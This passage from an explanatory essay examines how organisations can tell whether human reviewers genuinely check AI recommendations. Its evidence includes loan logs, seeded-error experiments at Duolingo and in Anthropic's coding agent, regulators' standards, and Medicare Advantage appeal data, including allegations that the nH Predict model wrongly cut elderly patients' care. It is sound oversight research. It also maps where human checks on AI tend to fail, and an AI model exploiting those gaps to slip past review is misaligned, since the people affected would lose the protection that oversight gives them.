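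Careless acceptances also make the model look good, because a developer who looks for the model's faults in the overrides will find few. The EDPS concedes that 95 per cent agreement may reflect justified trust in a good tool, so the figure is a reason to investigate the reviewers but doesn't prove they were careless.

### Why competent reviewers miss errors

Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. In an *error of commission*, a person follows a wrong recommendation despite available evidence against it, as the loan officer would have done by refusing the electrician whose signed contract was on the desk. In an *error of omission*, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. If the bank's software normally flags forged payslips but misses one, an officer who relies on the flags won't look for it. The log records an error of commission as an acceptance, but it may have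 no row for an error of omission, as with the hospital alerts that stopped appearing.

Rare errors are especially hard to catch. The EDPS describes the decline in vigilance as a well-documented effect in jobs that consist of supervising machines, and part of the reason is that rarer errors take longer to find. Suppose an officer needs ten minutes to read a loan file properly and catches every error that way. If the model is wrong in one case in ten, the officer finds an error about every 100 minutes. If it is wrong in one case in 100, the officer finds one about every 17 hours and gets very little practice at catching them.

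The officer also has good reason for self-doubt. Suppose the model makes the right yes-or-no decision 99 per cent of the time, the officer alone would be right 85 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 15.7 per cent of cases, and the officer will be right in only about one in 18 of those. Unless the officer had information the model lacked, they would do best to defer. But an officer who always defers catches none of the model's mistakes, and may not notice if the model gets worse. The EDPS quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 that organisations give operators "an impossible task" when they ask them to check automation that was installed because it does the job better.

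Some experts instead rely too little on AI. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, an AI system correctly identified every confirmed case of a dangerously narrowed heart valve, while cardiologists working alone misdiagnosed the condition 20.6 per cent of the time. Having the system's help barely changed how they reported, particularly among the most experienced. The review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes clinicians who reject correct outputs and accept incorrect ones that fit what they already believed. A doctor who accepts a wrong output may therefore have thought hard about the case and made the same mistake as the system.

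### Signs in the log

Analysts who suspect that nobody is checking the AI's recommendations usually start by comparing reviewers. The table shows three invented officers at the electrician's bank, each with 500 recommendations. "Borderline" cases have scores close to the cut-off.

| | Officer 27 | Officer 8 | Officer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cases accepted | 291 of 300 (97%) | 466 of 480 (97%) | 297 of 300 (99%) |
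| Borderline cases accepted | 150 of 200 (75%) | 15 of 20 (75%) | 198 of 200 (99%) |
| All cases accepted | 88% | 96% | 99% |
| Median time per case | 6 minutes | 4 minutes | 25 seconds |

Officers 8 and 27 treat each kind of case alike, but Officer 8 gets easier cases and so looks much less critical on the overall acceptance rate. Chance also matters when there are few cases. If officers normally override 10 per cent of recommendations, an attentive one will still accept 30 in a row about one time in 24. Even after allowing for luck and difficulty, a high acceptance rate may simply mean that the model was right, or that reviewers aren't free to disagree. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort the unemployed into three categories, which advisers were formally allowed to change. The EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because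 they feared scrutiny from above, so an adviser there could have read every file closely and still accepted every category.

Review time helps show whether an officer read a file or just clicked through it, provided the analyst knows how long reading takes. A 1,500-word loan file takes about six minutes at an ordinary reading speed, so Officer 31 can't have read such files in 25 seconds. But the officer may have read them on paper before opening the screen, or may know which two fields decide most cases. A long review time is weak evidence of care, since the officer may have left the window open during a phone call. The bank could time several officers on a sample of files and set a different minimum for each type of case. As the EDPS points out, checking that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is breaking the law.

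A careful reviewer should normally disagree more often when the model's confidence is low or the case is hard. Officer 27 does, but Officer 31 accepts 99 per cent of the model's decisions in these cases and 99 per cent in the rest. This may have an innocent explanation. The screen may not display the score, or Officer 31 may see no point in changing a decision that could reasonably go either way, since lending and refusing have almost the same expected value near the bank's cut-off. Officer 27's pattern does not prove thorough checking either, because a reviewer who looks hard only at borderline cases will miss the mistakes the model makes when its confidence is high.

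Analysts also follow reviewers over time. If acceptances rise and review times fall over an officer's first year, the officer may be growing complacent, or may have learned which recommendations need a second look. A better version of the model could also produce the trend, as could the departure of colleagues who disliked it. The analyst can rule out these two explanations by following the same people within one model version. Complacency and skill are harder to separate because they can produce identical log entries.

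Large differences between reviewers on similar cases are another warning sign. If one officer overrides 25 per cent of borderline recommendations and a colleague overrides 1 per cent, the colleague may be missing errors or the first officer may be overriding needlessly, but experts can also reasonably disagree. Duolingo, which uses trained supervisors for its online English test, gives the example of deciding whether someone who looks away from the screen is thinking or consulting forbidden material. Cases that look similar in the log may also have differed in ways it doesn't show, for example if one branch meets its customers and another deals with them by post. Small differences between reviewers don't show that they are checking carefully, because they may all be accepting every recommendation.

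Officer 31 looks bad on almost every measure but could be a team leader who countersigns files that a colleague has already spent half an hour checking. The bank can use the log to decide which officers to test, but it still has to run the test.

### Planting known errors

Seeding errors directly tests whether reviewers catch them. Airport security does this with Threat Image Projection, software that inserts fictional weapons or other threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells the screener whether they caught each one. The EDPS recommends it as a model for other kinds of oversight. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026), a commentary by a governance adviser, proposes that any executive who counts human review as a safeguard do the same, and also set thresholds at which a person must make the decision instead of the machine.

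A bank that did this would need to intercept the seeded decisions before they reached a customer, and keep them out of its override statistics and training data. It would also need to know how often officers reject sound recommendations, since an officer who rejects everything catches every seeded error. The bank would do better to pool a whole team's results before drawing conclusions, because one officer's result means little on its own. If an officer catches 12 of 20 seeded errors, or 60 per cent, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 per cent.

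Seeding can also change what it measures. If officers start to meet an error every day instead of every fortnight, they will probably pay more attention, which is good for the bank's customers but means that the catch rate overstates how well they performed before. The choice of errors also matters, because an absurd recommendation, such as lending €20,000 to someone with no income, tests only whether the officer is paying any attention. False recommendations test for errors of commission. To test for errors of omission, the bank would have to take a case with a known problem, remove the warning, and see whether anyone noticed.

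### False cheating flags at Duolingo

*When Machines Mislead* (Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee, 2025), written by three Duolingo employees, reports a seeding experiment on working reviewers. People take the Duolingo English Test at home, and supervisors called proctors review the recordings afterwards. A Duolingo model analyses typing rhythm for signs that a person is copying from another source. When it flags someone, a proctor watches the video and accepts or rejects the flag. The model wrongly flags about 1 per cent of people who are not copying.

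The researchers randomly selected 170 sessions in which the model had raised no copying flag, proctors had found no misconduct and nobody had asked for a second review. They added a false flag to each and secretly mixed the sessions into the proctors' normal work. The test takers already had their certified scores, so the experiment could not hurt them. In the first round, in January and February 2025, proctors rejected only 50 per cent of the false flags.

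These same proctors consistently scored above 90 per cent on Duolingo's routine accuracy checks, according to ZenML's *Engineering Human-AI Interaction for High-Stakes Exam Proctoring* (2026), a summary of a talk by Duolingo. The paper does not report that figure, and ZenML gives no details of the checks, but the two results are compatible. If 95 of every 100 flags in ordinary work are correct, a proctor who accepts all of them is right 95 per cent of the time. Accuracy checks drawn from ordinary flags would hardly test whether a proctor can reject a bad one.

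Duolingo decided that the problem was how proctors used the flags, because the model already raised few false alarms and the company considered the proctors skilled. ZenML describes this as a problem of interface and interaction design, but Duolingo changed only its written guidelines. Under the old guidelines, proctors were to look for irregular typing, unusual body movements or irregular eye movements. Irregular typing is roughly what the flag reports, so a proctor could treat the flag itself as confirmation. In the new guidelines, Duolingo replaced irregular typing with the presence of an external resource and told proctors not to uphold a flag if they saw nothing suspicious in the video.

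In July 2025, the researchers repeated the experiment with 170 different sessions, and proctors rejected 71 per cent of the false flags. In a statistical model that allows for differences between proctors, the odds of rejection were about 2.4 times as high as before. No comparison group kept using the old guidelines, so other changes between winter and summer may have contributed. Proctors also rejected 13 per cent of the flags that the model had really raised, up from 9 per cent. Nobody knows how many of those flags were correct, so proctors could have caught more false alarms or missed more cheating.

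The average hid large differences by nationality. In the first round, proctors rejected 68 per cent of false flags on American, Canadian and French test takers, 40 per cent of those on Indians and 18 per cent of those on Chinese. The figures later rose to 87, 58 and 71 per cent. With just 15 to 30 people in each group, only the increase for Chinese test takers was statistically clear. Belzak and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between proctors and test takers may explain the differences, since 70 per cent of proctors come from the Americas or Europe. A bank that seeds errors should likewise check whether its officers protect some groups of customers better than others.

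Duolingo did change the screen to fix a different problem. According to ZenML, the screen used to ask proctors whether the model was right to detect headphones. If the object was a hearing aid, proctors answered "no" to avoid accusing the test taker, even though the model had correctly recognised something that looked like headphones. The company now asks separately whether the model's detection was correct and whether the test taker broke a rule.

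### Reviewers who see the model fail

Most of Duolingo's flags were reliable. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the whole system deteriorates. They call their 48 participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 heartbeat recordings and classified them as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. The researchers told them that the system had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but it was right in only nine of the first ten cases, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In those last ten, the image on the screen did not match the sound, a further clue that something was wrong.

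The participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first ten cases to 58 per cent in the last ten, where chance would have given 50 per cent. At first they were less accurate than the system. As the system got worse, they became more accurate than it was, but less accurate than people working unaided.

Half of the participants had to record their own answer before seeing the system's. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, and the EDPS suggests that auditors consider it as a way to reduce automation bias. It did not help here. In the last ten cases, participants who answered first were right 52 per cent of the time after seeing the system's answer, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw it from the start. The unaided answers of those who answered first had not become less accurate during the experiment, so they were replacing correct answers with wrong ones.

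Participants' ratings suggest a reason, since their confidence in their own initial diagnoses fell sooner than their trust in the system. They seem to have taken each disagreement as evidence that their own diagnosis was wrong, which would have been reasonable if the system had been as accurate as advertised. Schlicker and colleagues call this interpretation tentative.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when asked directly about changes. Yet a log of their answers would have revealed the failure, because the override rate at least doubled. In the first ten cases, the reported accuracy implies a rate of at most 29 per cent. In the last ten, the system was always wrong, so every correct answer was an override, and the rate was 58 per cent. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers, who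 can track many cases at once, may be better placed than individual doctors to detect malfunctions. Real failures are usually smaller and slower than this one, so they would be harder to detect in a hospital's log.

Explanations are not a reliable remedy either. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with help from a machine-learning system. The clinicians' choices became less accurate when the system gave a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation.

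Accepting most of an AI's answers can still improve results overall. ZenML summarises research from the Wharton business school in which people accepted an AI's answers 80 per cent of the time even when they were wrong. Correct answers raised people's performance by 25 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by 15. If those effects held at other error rates, people would gain on average from any AI that was right more than 37.5 per cent of the time. An organisation could therefore be right to adopt a system even if its reviewers catch few errors, but it should not count those reviewers as a safeguard.

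### Approvals and interruptions in coding tools

A user of a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, gets far more requests for approval than a loan officer would. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of requests for permission to act but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents. The 97 per cent approval rate does not by itself show carelessness, because users are evidently willing to say no and most permission requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

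Anthropic ran a seeding experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent among testers who saw the command early in a session and about 5 per cent among those who had already answered 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

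The testers had less to lose than ordinary programmers because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the experiment to support replacing most permission requests with an automated check. Still, the 13.6 per cent catch rate for the seeded command makes it much less likely that ordinary users were careful. Their 97 per cent approval rate alone could have reflected careful users approving harmless commands.

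Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that people who manually approve fewer of an AI agent's actions have not necessarily stopped checking them. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while those with about 750 did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent between messages from the user.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

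That is plausible, but part of the increase is probably mechanical, because a user who has to approve every action can refuse a bad one and so has little need to interrupt. Also, not all interruptions are corrections. Anthropic's model Claude classified the reasons for 500,000 of them, and 32 per cent were to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user already had enough help to carry on alone. The comparison is also between newer and more experienced users, and people who found the agent unreliable may have given up long before their 750th session.

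A log for a coding agent should therefore record interruptions and later corrections as well as approvals. Even with a complete log, developers couldn't tell how many harmful actions nobody stopped, so the seeded test is still the better evidence of that number.

### What regulators count as a real review

In British data-protection law, careless acceptance can change the legal status of a decision. Special rules apply to significant decisions that software makes with "no meaningful human involvement", a phrase introduced by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The changes took effect on 5 February 2026, according to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026). *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment software by the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), asks whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority,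 discretion and competence to change it. If the person just applies the system's output without considering whether it was appropriate, the employer has made a solely automated decision and must apply legal safeguards, including letting candidates contest it.

Most of the employers the ICO spoke to believed their managers were meaningfully involved, but the evidence suggested otherwise. In one case study, a tool rated candidates green, amber or red. The manager had been trained to review everyone, but concentrated on the green candidates and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. An employer that looked only at the manager's average review time could miss this, because the time spent on green candidates would raise the average. Employers should calculate review times and override rates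 separately for each rating.

An employer can't fix the problem by offering an appeal. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement, which happens while the decision is being made, from human intervention, a review that the affected person can request after a solely automated decision. The law requires an appeal as one of the safeguards for solely automated decisions, so offering one does not make them human decisions.

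The ICO connected this test to monitoring data as early as 2019. In a passage reproduced in Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), it asks organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. Routine agreement alone is therefore not enough to fail a reviewer, and Officer 31 could pass by producing the colleague's notes on each file. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), published as a draft on 31 March, updates its general guidance and will inform a statutory code of practice.

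Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights takes a similar position in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a set of recommendations to the government published on 14 September that does not change the law. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes the committee's view that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. The heart-sound experiment suggests this is difficult, since participants who had formed their own view still abandoned correct answers. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need real permission to disagree and enough time to act on it. A commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*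 sets much the same conditions for hospitals and adds that reviewers need knowledge of the system.

The EDPS gives more detail on how an organisation could demonstrate meaningful review. It recommends regular external audits of how far staff depend on the system, whether they have enough time and information, and whether their managers welcome disagreement. It also suggests having a second person check critical decisions, ideally without knowing the first person's decision, and training staff on real examples of the system's failures. It discusses a proposal that organisations publish the results of testing their human oversight, which could include the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers caught.

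Its account of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, shows why an audit must cover more than the reviewers. The scheme compared people's tax records with the income they had reported to the welfare agency, and sent debt notices when the two did not match. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review because management set targets for the number issued. An audit that seeded errors in that queue would probably have found that staff caught very few, and more training would have helped little while the targets stayed in place.

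## The view that the customer's reaction is the better evidence

The case for starting with the people a decision affects is that they often know things the reviewer doesn't. Someone who received a Robodebt notice often knew what they had earned and when, while the staff who processed it did not. A reviewer usually sees a file for a few minutes and never learns the outcome. A help-desk worker may close a ticket as solved because the customer stopped replying, which records a failure as a success, but the customer finds out whether the repair worked. Most chatbots have no reviewer, so the customer's reaction may be the only response in the log.

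Users also notice faults that language models miss. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took 1,000 real cases in which a user had objected to a chatbot's answer, and had two models revise the answer with and without the objection. The larger model addressed the user's complaint 89 per cent of the time when given it and 70 per cent when not. For the smaller model, the figures were 53 and 26 per cent.

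A model that has read an objection is bound to be better at answering it, so how often the models missed faults without feedback is more informative. Another model graded the responses, and human checkers agreed with its grades only weakly on the real conversations. They agreed much more when the researchers had planted the errors, for instance by deleting part of a database command so that it would erase every account instead of only the inactive ones. The larger model left 14 per cent of the planted errors uncorrected without feedback and 4 per cent with it.

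A stronger model could not replace the user as judge either. In the real cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem, the judge chose that revision 34 per cent of the time for the larger model and 54 per cent for the smaller one. A company that uses a model to grade its chatbot could therefore miss faults that customers have already pointed out.

However, customers can know whether their own problem was solved without knowing whether the output was right. The electrician knew that €12,000 would not buy her van, but she did not know how likely people like her were to default, so her complaint is little help in judging the credit model.

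### Stated and implied signals

Of the dissatisfaction signals in this table, the first three are stated and the rest are implied. Each can have another explanation:

| Signal | Why it may point to a bad output | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Low rating | The customer thought the answer was poor | Anger about the price or the wait |
| Complaint | The customer describes what went wrong | A correct but unwelcome decision |
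| Appeal | The customer thinks a second look would change the result | Appealing costs nothing |
| Rephrasing | The first answer missed the point | The customer has thought of a better question |
| Repeat contact | The problem came back | A new problem |
| Leaving | The customer gave up | The customer got what they needed |
| Asking for a human | The system could not help | The customer never wanted to talk to a machine |

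Stated signals are easier to interpret, but most customers never send one. Implied signals are far more common, but the two columns are hard to tell apart.

Search engines had this problem long before chatbots. Hardly anyone writes in to report poor results, so engineers learned to look for *query reformulation*. Someone who searches for "jaguar speed", clicks on nothing and then types "jaguar animal top speed" probably didn't find the answer the first time. But people also refine a search because the first results taught them something. Leaving without a click is harder to interpret, since the answer may have been on the results page.

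### Detecting dissatisfaction in conversations

Chatbot users often explain in words what was wrong, which gives analysts more information. *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues, 2024) describes SPUR, a method in which a language model writes its own scoring guide. The model extracts the reasons for satisfaction or dissatisfaction from labelled conversations, condenses them into a list of criteria, and scores new conversations against the list. One criterion for a bank's chatbot might be "the customer repeats a question that the assistant has already answered". Analysts can see which criteria lowered a score. SPUR was also more accurate than methods that convert the text into numbers and train a classifier on them. It has no neutral category, so *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025), which used SPUR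 as a baseline, counted scores near zero as neutral.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for the exact words in which a user reacts to an answer, rather than scoring whole conversations. One of them read 300 conversations, of which 223 were usable, and found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 conversations. Users repeated or rephrased their request 37 times, asked for clarification 24 times, corrected the model 18 times, told it that it was wrong without saying why 13 times, and praised it only 9 times.

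The researchers then had a language model do the same job. It found 58 of the 101 pieces of feedback, a *recall* of 58 per cent. It flagged 134 passages in all, so its *precision*, the share of flagged passages that were really feedback, was 43 per cent. The model produced 173,859 examples from a million conversations. If its precision was the same, only about 75,000 of them were real feedback. Some of the false alarms were debatable. After being told how the chatbot worked, one user asked "Can I make you on my own computer?", which could be a new question or a sign that the explanation had left something out.

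Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, set a harder test by labelling every user message after the first in 109 conversations. With new instructions that included worked examples, GPT-4o-mini reached a precision of 61 per cent and a recall of 36 per cent. With the 2024 instructions, it had a precision of 76 per cent and a recall of 27 per cent, so the model found more feedback with the new instructions but also raised more false alarms. People found the task difficult too. Two of the researchers who labelled some of the same conversations agreed substantially, but far from perfectly.

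All of these figures measure whether software can find dissatisfaction that an outside reader can see, but outsiders are often wrong about what other people feel. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the responses that disappointed them. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8 per cent followed a disappointing response. The researchers ranked the messages by how dissatisfied the user seemed, then averaged the precision at every cut-off. Random ranking would score about 17.8 per cent. The best method scored 33 per cent, and GPT-5.1, given the user's message without any training examples, scored 26 per cent.

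Another result in the same study counts against the view that the customer's reaction is the better evidence. One of the best methods, a small trained classifier, scored 33 per cent when it read the user's reply and 32 per cent when it read only the chatbot's response. GPT-5.1 did improve when it read the reply, but it started from a lower score. The study used so few conversations that small differences mean little. Still, people can be disappointed without showing it in their next message, and even a better detector couldn't find it there.

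Context sometimes helps to interpret a user's reaction. One user asked for an Instagram profile text for an Apple Watch shop and answered the result with "SHORTER", which is hard to interpret without the original request. But GPT-5.1 did worse when Saito and colleagues gave it the chatbot's previous response as well as the user's message. It seems to have misclassified ordinary changes of subject as annoyance.

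Knowing the customer helps more. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses 6,474 chatbot responses that 90 Chinese users rated from 1 to 5, and counts 3 or below as dissatisfied. It measures detection by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector. A scorer modelled on SPUR reached 0.30, and one that also had a summary of the user's past ratings and preferences reached 0.37. Another method reused a score from the same user's earlier conversations and predicted the ratings better than any of the general-purpose judges, which suggests that much of a rating depends on who gives it.

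These detectors are too weak to label individual conversations reliably. They are more useful for comparing large groups, but even there they understate the differences. Suppose a detector catches 60 per cent of dissatisfied messages and wrongly flags 15 per cent of the rest. If the true share of dissatisfied messages doubles from 10 to 20 per cent, the flagged share rises only from 19.5 to 24 per cent. An analyst can correct for this with a hand-labelled sample:

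p = (q − f) / (r − f)

Here q is the flagged share, r is the recall, f is the share of other messages that the detector wrongly flags, and p is the estimated true share. With q at 24 per cent, the formula gives (0.24 − 0.15) / (0.60 − 0.15), or 20 per cent. If a new version of the chatbot changes how people write to it, r and f may change too, and the analyst needs a new sample. Public test data may make both r and f look better than they are, because most of the conversations in the standard collections are with satisfied users, as *CAUSE* points out.

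People on phone calls can sound annoyed while choosing polite words, but models that process speech directly may miss the annoyance. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) tested eight such models. Seven detected strong acted anger, but none reported mild frustration in the voice unless the words expressed it too. The voices were synthetic, so real callers may be easier or harder to read.

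### Grouping conversations by subject

A developer can detect that customers are unhappy without knowing what they are unhappy about. Reading thousands of chats would take too long and expose private details to staff. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to study how people use Claude without reading their conversations. *Clio* (2024) and *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such tools, describe how it works.

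A language model first summarises features of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted help with, and leaves out names and other personal details. A second model converts one of each conversation's summaries into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. The k-means algorithm then sorts the conversations into groups. It places a chosen number of centre points, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, and moves each point to the middle of its group, repeating the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Clio discards groups with few conversations or users, such as those with fewer than 50 conversations. A third model describes each remaining group, and a fourth grades the description for privacy from 1 to 5.

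Analysts explore the result on a map, where they can zoom in from a broad category such as writing help to one as narrow as writing a dark comedy. They can also colour the groups by another feature, such as language or conversation length. A bank with a similar tool could colour its groups by the share of dissatisfied customers. If a group about van loans stood out, the bank could examine the matching rows of its decision log.

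Dropping small groups protects individuals' privacy, but it also hides rare faults. Clio would therefore be a poor way to find a fault like the missing heart drug at Mass General Brigham, which a single comment exposed.

### Tracing complaints to decisions

Complaints usually arrive in a different system from the decision log, so the bank has to match the two. This is easy if the decision letter carries a reference number and the complaint form has a field for it. Otherwise an analyst has to search by name and date, and may pick the wrong decision if the customer applied twice. The matched log entry shows which model version was in use on the day of the decision, which the bank may have replaced by the time the complaint arrives. It also shows whether an officer changed the recommendation. An officer chose the electrician's €12,000, and without that field the bank would blame its model for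 the figure.

Comparing versions then takes some care. Suppose the bank replaced version 4.1 with 4.2 in September, and at the end of January an analyst counts the complaints about the previous calendar year's refusals. The figures are invented.

| | Version 4.1 | Version 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 12,000 | 8,000 |
| Refusals | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Complaints so far | 240 | 120 |
| Complaints so far per 1,000 decisions | 20 | 15 |
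| Complaints within 30 days of the decision | 96 | 96 |
| The same, per 1,000 decisions | 8 | 12 |
| The same, per 1,000 refusals | 40 | 40 |

Version 4.1 has drawn more complaints per decision, but its customers have had longer to complain. If the analyst counts only complaints made within 30 days, version 4.2 looks worse. This is because it refuses 30 per cent of applicants, compared with 20 per cent for version 4.1, and the people it refuses complain just as often as before (last row). The analyst needs an audit sample to judge whether the extra refusals were justified, since refused applicants rarely know how a better model would have scored them.

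The analyst can make the same comparison between groups of customers, using the same time limit and counting complaints per refusal.

### Appeals against American health insurers

An appeal is the most informative kind of complaint because someone reviews the case again and records a result. The largest public collection of these results comes from Medicare, the US government's health insurance program, which mainly covers people over 65. More than half of its members have a Medicare Advantage plan, which a private insurer runs for a fixed payment per person. These insurers require prior authorization (approval in advance) for many treatments and use AI to review some of the requests. The published figures don't separate AI-assisted decisions from the rest.

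*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health-policy research organisation KFF, has the latest annual figures. Insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7 per cent. Patients and their doctors appealed against 11.5 per cent of those denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7 per cent of the denials that were appealed.

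The insurers reversed about four in five of the denials that were appealed, but only about 9 per cent of all their denials (0.115 × 0.807). Even if an appeal always reaches the right answer, we can tell from the appeals alone only that the true error rate is between 9 per cent, if every denial that nobody appealed was correct, and 98 per cent, if they were all wrong.

A random audit can estimate how often denials are wrong. The Office of Inspector General of the US health department drew 250 prior authorization denials at random from one week in June 2019. Coding experts reviewed every file, and doctors examined some of the medical records. Its report, *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), estimates that 13 per cent of the denied requests met Medicare's rules. With 250 cases, the true figure could easily be a few points higher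 or lower, but it could not be anywhere near 80 per cent.

The table combines that 13 per cent with KFF's appeal figures for the same year, when people appealed against 7.5 per cent of denials and won just over 80 per cent of those appeals. It assumes that appeals reverse only wrongful denials.

| Per 1,000 denials | Appealed | Not appealed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly denied | 60 | 70 | 130 |
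| Rightly denied | 15 | 855 | 870 |
| Total | 75 | 925 | 1,000 |

On these figures, nearly half of the people with a good case appealed, compared with fewer than one in 50 of the others. That difference alone explains why 80 per cent of appeals succeeded when only 13 per cent of denials were wrong. The 70 wrongful denials that nobody appealed matter just as much, because a developer who studied only appeals would never see them. The true number may be higher. According to Advisory Board (2022), a health-care research firm, the audit found that insurers had reversed only about 3 per cent of their denials, which would leave at least three-quarters of the wrongful ones in place.

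*Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint* (2023), filed against UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, makes this mistake. It alleges that UnitedHealth used a model called nH Predict to cut short the care of elderly patients, knowing that the model had "a 90% error rate". The model estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing them with six million earlier patients. The 90 per cent is the plaintiffs' estimate of the share of appealed denials that are reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. If both figures were right, the reversals would cover fewer than two denials in 1,000 and would provide almost no evidence about the rest. However, the 0.2 per cent comes from a study of a different type of insurance, the plans people buy on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces.

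UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, denies the allegations. The court has dismissed most of the original claims and has not certified the case as a class action. It has allowed the plaintiffs to seek evidence about the use of nH Predict (Chipman and Graham, *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, 2026), so the decision records may eventually be more informative than the appeals.

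### When nearly every appeal succeeds

The Inspector General has since examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which care for people recovering from illness or surgery. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covers 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers denied 12 per cent of requests. People appealed against 18 per cent of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95 per cent of the appealed denials. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 per cent of its appealed denials, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

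The Inspector General had a record of each request, so it could see which companies' denials were reversed. Half of all requests went through naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary and the developer of nH Predict. It denied 14 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent for insurers that handled requests themselves and 9 per cent for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97 per cent of the naviHealth denials that people appealed. The Medicare Rights Center, a patients' organisation, quotes a news report that naviHealth uses AI to examine people's care needs. None of this shows that software caused the denials. The lawsuit is mainly about nH Predict's estimates of when care should end, whereas these were denials of admission, and the published figures don't show what staff saw on their screens.

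The Inspector General also found that insurers denied 40 per cent of requests from people already living in nursing homes, compared with 11 per cent from everyone else. This might be a fault, or insurers might think the home already provides some of the care, and the report recommends finding out which.

Even an overturn rate of 95 per cent doesn't prove that 95 per cent of the appealed denials were mistakes. Some of the original requests may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied with the appeal, so the first decision was reasonable on the information available. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests another reason for reversals. If an insurer upholds its denial, an independent body hears the case next, and losing there lowers the plan's public quality rating. An insurer that expects few appeals may find it cheaper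 to give in to all of them.

The opposing view is that an insurer that reverses a denial is admitting the denial was wrong. In a July letter to UnitedHealthcare, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) quoted the Inspector General's statement that each overturned denial involved medically necessary care that Medicare covered.

Reversal rates for other kinds of care offer a rough check. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* reports that the same 19 insurers reversed only 36 per cent of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals and 43 per cent for inpatient rehabilitation, so they are clearly willing to defend some denials. But those stays cost Medicare about $43,000 and $24,000 on average, compared with $16,000 for a nursing facility, so insurers would also have the most reason to give in on nursing-facility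 stays. The pattern fits both explanations. A random sample of the nursing-facility denials, including those that nobody appealed, would help to tell them apart.

### Customers who say nothing

Chatbot users often stay silent about errors too. Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite a sample of 100 conversations with a 2019 chatbot that contained 48 errors but only 11 pieces of feedback. Feedback was more than twice as common in the newer conversations they studied, and they expect it to keep rising as people learn that they can talk to a chatbot naturally. This answers the objection about silence only partly at best, because nobody counted the errors in the newer conversations.

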